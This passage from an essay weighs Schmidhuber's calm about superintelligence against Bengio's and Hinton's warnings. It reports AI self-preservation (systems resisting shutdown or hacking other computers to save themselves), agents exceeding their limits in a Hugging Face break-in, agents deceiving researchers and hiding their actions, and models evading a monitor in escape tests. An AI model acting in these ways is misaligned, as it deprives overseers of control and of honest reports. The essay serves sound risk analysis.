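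That is a sensible way to judge self-driving cars, because their accidents are frequent enough to count and society survives them, but nobody can collect statistics on an accident that ends civilisation. Schmidhuber had also accepted that intelligent beings can do enormous damage by mistake. He acknowledged in The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) that humans have accidentally wiped out many species, including some they never knew about.

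Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggests a formula for thinking about several routes to catastrophe together. In a simplified version, let *A* be the chance that someone builds an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. If that happens, *B* is the chance that people use it to cause one, and *C* the chance that it pursues a harmful aim nobody gave it. *D* is the chance that existing defences hold. The risk is then:

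*A* × [1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*)

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the two dangers arises. With invented values of 50% for *A*, 20% for *B*, 10% for *C* and 90% for *D*, the total risk is 1.4%. Setting *B* to zero, which removes misuse, lowers the total to 0.5%. Misuse is the larger danger here, as Schmidhuber believes, but more than a third of the risk remains without it. If the defences hold only 70% of the time, the original total triples to 4.2%.

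A single value for *D* favours his side, because defences against criminals may do little against an AI that its operator trusts and has already given network access.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was something like this. OpenAI had not wanted its agents to leave their test, so the intruder was the defenders' own tool and there was no bad actor in Schmidhuber's sense. Bengio had said in January that laboratories were already seeing AI systems resist shutdown or try to save themselves by hacking other computers, according to Business Today.

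The July break-in is good evidence that AI can do harm that no person intends, but much weaker evidence about extinction. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting attempts to shut them down.

Some of those abilities are improving. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated test environments, evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions more often than earlier ones did. Because the models were following instructions, the result is evidence of their abilities but doesn't show what they would do unprompted.

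Schneier expected in 2023 that people would see new security risks "coming long before they get here". The Hugging Face break-in fits that fairly well, and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. But an early warning is useful only if later failures resemble the early ones, and a more capable AI might hide its first attempts to gain control. Whether it would try at all depends on its goals. Hinton thinks gaining control would help an AI with almost any goal, while Schmidhuber expects such an AI to lose interest in people and leave.

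## Would a superintelligence leave people alone?

Schmidhuber is calm about machines that nobody can fully control because he thinks the most intelligent ones will be more interested in other things than in harming people. He had expressed parts of this view by 2011 but gave most of his reasons later.

### How the forecast developed

In June 2011 XiXiDu, a user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, emailed AI researchers about the risks and published Schmidhuber's answers in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011). When asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe people out, Schmidhuber replied, "Low for the next few months," and gave no figure for any longer period. He rated the chance that an AI of human level or below would turn itself into a massively superhuman one within hours or days as "high for the next few decades", mostly because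 some of his own group's work seemed "almost there".

Part of that work was the Gödel machine, a design for recursive self-improvement that he published in 2003. It starts with a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, and a program that searches for mathematical proofs. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful by that formula. In principle this gives its makers some control, because every later version serves the goals of the first. Schmidhuber made this point in a Reddit discussion, quoted in the Slate Star Codex blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, in which he also called Stuart Russell's concerns about AI risk "reasonable".

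But the proof covers only the formula, which may not capture what its author meant, and other people can start their own machines with other formulas. Schmidhuber therefore told XiXiDu that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". Once somebody posts a workable recipe for these machines, he wrote, many users will give them goals that partly conflict with human ones. He expected physics and the supply of resources to determine which AIs multiply, and the survivors to define in hindsight which values were good.

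One reader, jimrandomh, agreed with all this and was shocked that Schmidhuber hadn't drawn the conclusion that seemed to follow, that nobody who finds such a recipe should publish it.

Another reader, Manfred, doubted Schmidhuber's claim that a blueprint already existed for an AI that solves almost all problems almost as fast as possible. The blueprint relies on a search method by Marcus Hutter, whose running time on a problem *x* is at most about (1 + *ε*) × *t*(*x*) + *c*. Here *t*(*x*) is the time the fastest provably correct program needs, *ε* is a small number and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *x*. Manfred pointed out that *c* could be absurdly large, perhaps 2 to the power of a million. No computer could ever take that many steps, so Hutter's result was weak evidence that rapid self-improvement was close.

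By 2017 Schmidhuber was offering reasons not to worry. When the consulting firm BCG asked him whether superintelligence might be dangerous, he replied that people are smarter than ants but don't kill them for that reason, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people. In *Falling Walls*, an essay for Scientific American that year, he expected most AIs to move into space, because our biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light and robots are much better suited to space than people are. There they would build self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt and spread through the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. He wrote that people would play no significant part in this, but "that's OK."

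On the podcast in June 2023, Schmidhuber said that nobody could fully guarantee that advanced AI systems would have human values, but he also saw a strong bias towards AI that is good for people. In his 2024 talk, he attributed this bias to companies competing to sell products that customers think are good for them. According to Metacast, he also argued in an interview released in January 2025, but filmed earlier, that superintelligent AI scientists would be fascinated by their own origins and motivated to protect life. He dismissed the idea of a single superintelligence as unrealistic.

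His prediction hardly changed over these years. He still expected many AIs with conflicting goals and a future in which people matter little, and he still saw no guarantee that the AIs would share human values. He added reasons to be relaxed about this, which he may already have had in mind in 2011, when he was only answering someone else's questions. None of these reasons solves the problem he described then, and at best they make it less likely to matter.

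### The argument in four steps

Put together from these interviews, his case runs roughly as follows.

1. Advanced AIs will have many different goals, some of them self-chosen.
2. Almost all the matter and energy they could use is in space.
3. Intelligent beings are interested mainly in others who share their goals, because those are the ones they can work with or have to compete against.
4. The most capable AIs will therefore have little reason to fight people, and most will go elsewhere.

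### Many AIs or one?

The variety of goals is plausible, since many companies and countries are already building AIs for different purposes. But loup-vaillant, another LessWrong reader, pointed out in 2011 that this variety is hard to reconcile with rapid self-improvement. If an AI can become massively superhuman within days, the first one to do so might take over before any rival catches up.

Suppose the leading AI is 30 days ahead of the next one. If capability doubles every day, the leader is about a billion times more capable. If it doubles every 18 months, roughly the pace at which Schmidhuber expects computing to get cheaper, the leader is only about 4% more capable. Many AIs could develop together at the slower pace, but hardly at the faster one, which Schmidhuber called likely in 2011. Replying to loup-vaillant, David Scott Krueger suggested that an AI without physical means might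 still run into practical obstacles, depending on what robots and networks exist. The leader might then have to wait for factories and power stations, as the others would.

Variety doesn't make people safe either. If each of 100 powerful AIs independently has a 1% chance of having a goal that leads it to destroy humanity, the chance that at least one has such a goal is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The others might stop it, but only if they cared what happened to people, and Schmidhuber expects most of them to be busy with other things. He also predicts "intense competition" among AIs. Two AIs fighting over a power grid could leave a country without electricity even if neither wanted to harm the people living there.

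### Leaving Earth

Schmidhuber is right about the sunlight, but an AI would start out on Earth, because the chips, power stations and rockets are here. It would need a lot of them before it could use the resources in space or build anything in the asteroid belt.

AIs could also expand into space without leaving Earth. In his 2017 essay, Schmidhuber wrote that AIs would "transform the solar system", which includes Earth. If they surrounded the sun with solar panels, crops on Earth would fail unless the AIs left a gap for sunlight.

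With that gap, they would lose less than a billionth of the sun's output. This is a good point in Schmidhuber's favour, because an AI that cared about people even slightly could spare them by giving up almost nothing. But an AI that didn't care at all would have no reason to give up even that small amount.

Curiosity might give a superintelligence the little bit of care that people need from it. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that AIs would be "super interested in us" as long as they didn't understand life and civilisation, which limits how long the interest would last. The curious AIs he designs are rewarded for solving problems they could not solve before, so they would presumably find people less rewarding once they understood them. Curiosity also doesn't guarantee kindness, since biologists who are fascinated by frogs still dissect them.

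### People and ants

The ant comparison is a fair answer to the claim that a more intelligent species must hate a less intelligent one, but a poor answer to Stephen Hawking's view that the real risk with AI "isn't malice, but competence". YHouse's *Symbiotic AI* (2018) quotes Hawking's example of someone who has nothing against ants but runs a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. Schmidhuber has conceded that people wipe out species by accident, so he can't say that indifference is harmless.

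Ants are also a convenient choice because there are thousands of species, they breed quickly, and people can destroy many nests without endangering them as a group. Humans are a single species of large animal that breeds slowly and needs farmland and fresh water. Gorillas and rhinos are more like us in these ways, and they have done much worse than ants.

People also have a power over AI that ants don't have over people. They own the data centres, so they could shut an AI down or build a rival to it. Schmidhuber believes that intelligent beings pay attention to their competitors. If he is right, an AI would have good reason to pay attention to people, at least until it could manage without them.

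The ant comparison also weakens the case for optimism about control. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly, which he treats as a separate problem from whether it would want to obey. Ants that could give people orders might ask for more sugar, but they couldn't say anything useful about farming policy. This supports Schmidhuber's doubts about guaranteeing human values, but it doesn't justify his calm about AI risk.

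In another LessWrong discussion, a reader divided the argument from Schmidhuber's forecast to human extinction into two steps. First, machines that are smarter and more complex than people become more powerful and end up in control of the future. Second, losing control is soon effectively fatal to people. The reader thought both steps were probably correct, but allowed that Schmidhuber might reject one or both.

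Schmidhuber seems to accept something close to the first step. In 2024 he said that almost all intelligence would be outside human brains in the "not so distant future". He disagrees with the second step, which doesn't follow automatically, because plenty of animals live under human control without dying out. But cattle survive in huge numbers because people want something from them, and AIs that had lost interest in people wouldn't have that reason to keep them alive.

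Existential risk includes a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so some people would call it an existential catastrophe if humanity survived but was confined to one planet while machines took the rest of the universe. Schmidhuber sees human civilisation as a step towards higher complexity and doesn't mind if it isn't the last step. This part of the disagreement is about values, so evidence about how AIs behave won't resolve it.

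### Hinton's subgoals

Schmidhuber says people should fear those who share their goals and have to fight over them. Hinton argues that an AI with different goals could still come into conflict with people because of the subgoals it works out while pursuing them. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton imagines asking an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide because they wanted a better world to live in.

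More intelligence helps an AI understand what people meant, but it doesn't make the AI care. Hinton said that today's systems are mainly concerned with achieving "whatever goal you give them". Staying switched on and having more control help with almost any goal, so he expects a much smarter AI to often take control simply because "that's the way to get stuff done". He thinks even a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside when its goal required it.

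Schmidhuber came closest to replying in his 2024 talk, when an audience member asked whether AI might become self-aware and escape human control. He said he didn't have "exactly a reassuring message" but saw little reason to worry. He then explained why simple self-aware machines had existed since 1991, but didn't address the question of control.

His explanation included a robot that illustrates, on a small scale, what worries Hinton. The robot's only objective is to get as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. It learns by itself to visit the charging station when its battery is low and to steer around anything in its way. This robot is harmless because it is weak and only has furniture to avoid, but Hinton's worry is about a far more capable system whose obstacle is a person trying to turn it off.

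It is unclear how likely Hinton thinks the worst outcome is. *Čuveni nobelovac* (Benčić, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction from AI within ten years was not an unreasonable estimate. Three days later, the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted him as putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%. He may consider the higher estimate reasonable without sharing it. Neither number deserves much weight, and the subgoal argument doesn't depend on them.

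### Bengio's scientist and Schmidhuber's

Bengio separates an AI's abilities from its goals. He calls an AI "superdangerous" if it outperforms people at a vast array of tasks, including strategic reasoning and manipulating people, and would threaten humanity if it had the wrong goals. Such an AI would do harm only if it had those goals or someone gave them to it, so one remedy is to build AI with no goals of its own. His non-profit, LawZero, is working on a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things without trying to make anything happen.

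Schmidhuber also wants to build an artificial scientist, but his would choose its own goals and experiments, as babies do. He said in 2024 that AIs without this freedom won't become as smart as those that have it. If he is right, the freer, more dangerous AIs will surpass Bengio's safer machine unless governments or companies hold them back.

Bengio has his own reasons for thinking a technical solution is not enough. He told Fortune (2026) in January that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands", and that LawZero's board existed partly to keep its work from becoming "a tool of domination". His research had made him more optimistic by then, but in November CBS News quoted him as saying, "We're racing towards huge dangers."

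### Can the market make AI friendly?

Schmidhuber's commercial argument is his best one for the near future. Companies lose customers if their products are unpleasant or unreliable, and an AI that breaks into a client's computers is bad for business. But the argument applies only to faults that buyers can notice. Drug companies also want to sell medicines that are good for people, and governments still test the medicines because patients can't tell from the packet whether a drug is safe. Hinton told *The Atlantic* that this comparison had resonated with members of Congress, according to Ma, and he wants independent evaluators to test AI models in the same way.

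Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. If one company's AI has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, a customer who refuses to buy it barely improves their own safety and may lose a useful product.

Even a company that wants to make its AI safe may not know how. Ma reported that OpenAI added safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in, but in September disclosed more hacks by its agents, some of which happened after it added them. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent these hacks, so wanting a safe AI was evidently not enough.

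Faults can also be hard to notice, even for the people who build these systems. Hinton pointed out that the agents behind the July break-in had worked together to deceive human researchers and hide what they did. This doesn't mean today's models want to harm anyone, but if an AI may hide its faults from its makers, customers are unlikely to find them.

Schmidhuber's two main reassurances also leave a gap. Market pressure applies to AIs that companies sell as tools, and the attractions of space apply to AIs that can build their own factories there. In between, there could be a period when AIs choose their own goals and no longer need customers, but still depend on Earth's power stations and mines. People and AIs would be most likely to compete for the same things during that period.

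Schmidhuber is now helping to bring superintelligence closer. In September 2026 he became chief scientific advisor to Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, and he will help guide its new laboratory for recursive self-improvement (*The Next Frontier*, 2026). In his statement on the appointment, he discusses robotics and AI that understands the physical world but does not mention risk. Sakana AI says his ideas shaped its Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code. The program tests its changes on programming tasks, whereas the 2003 design required proof that they were useful. Testing makes the program practical to build but gives up the guarantee that each version will serve the original goals.
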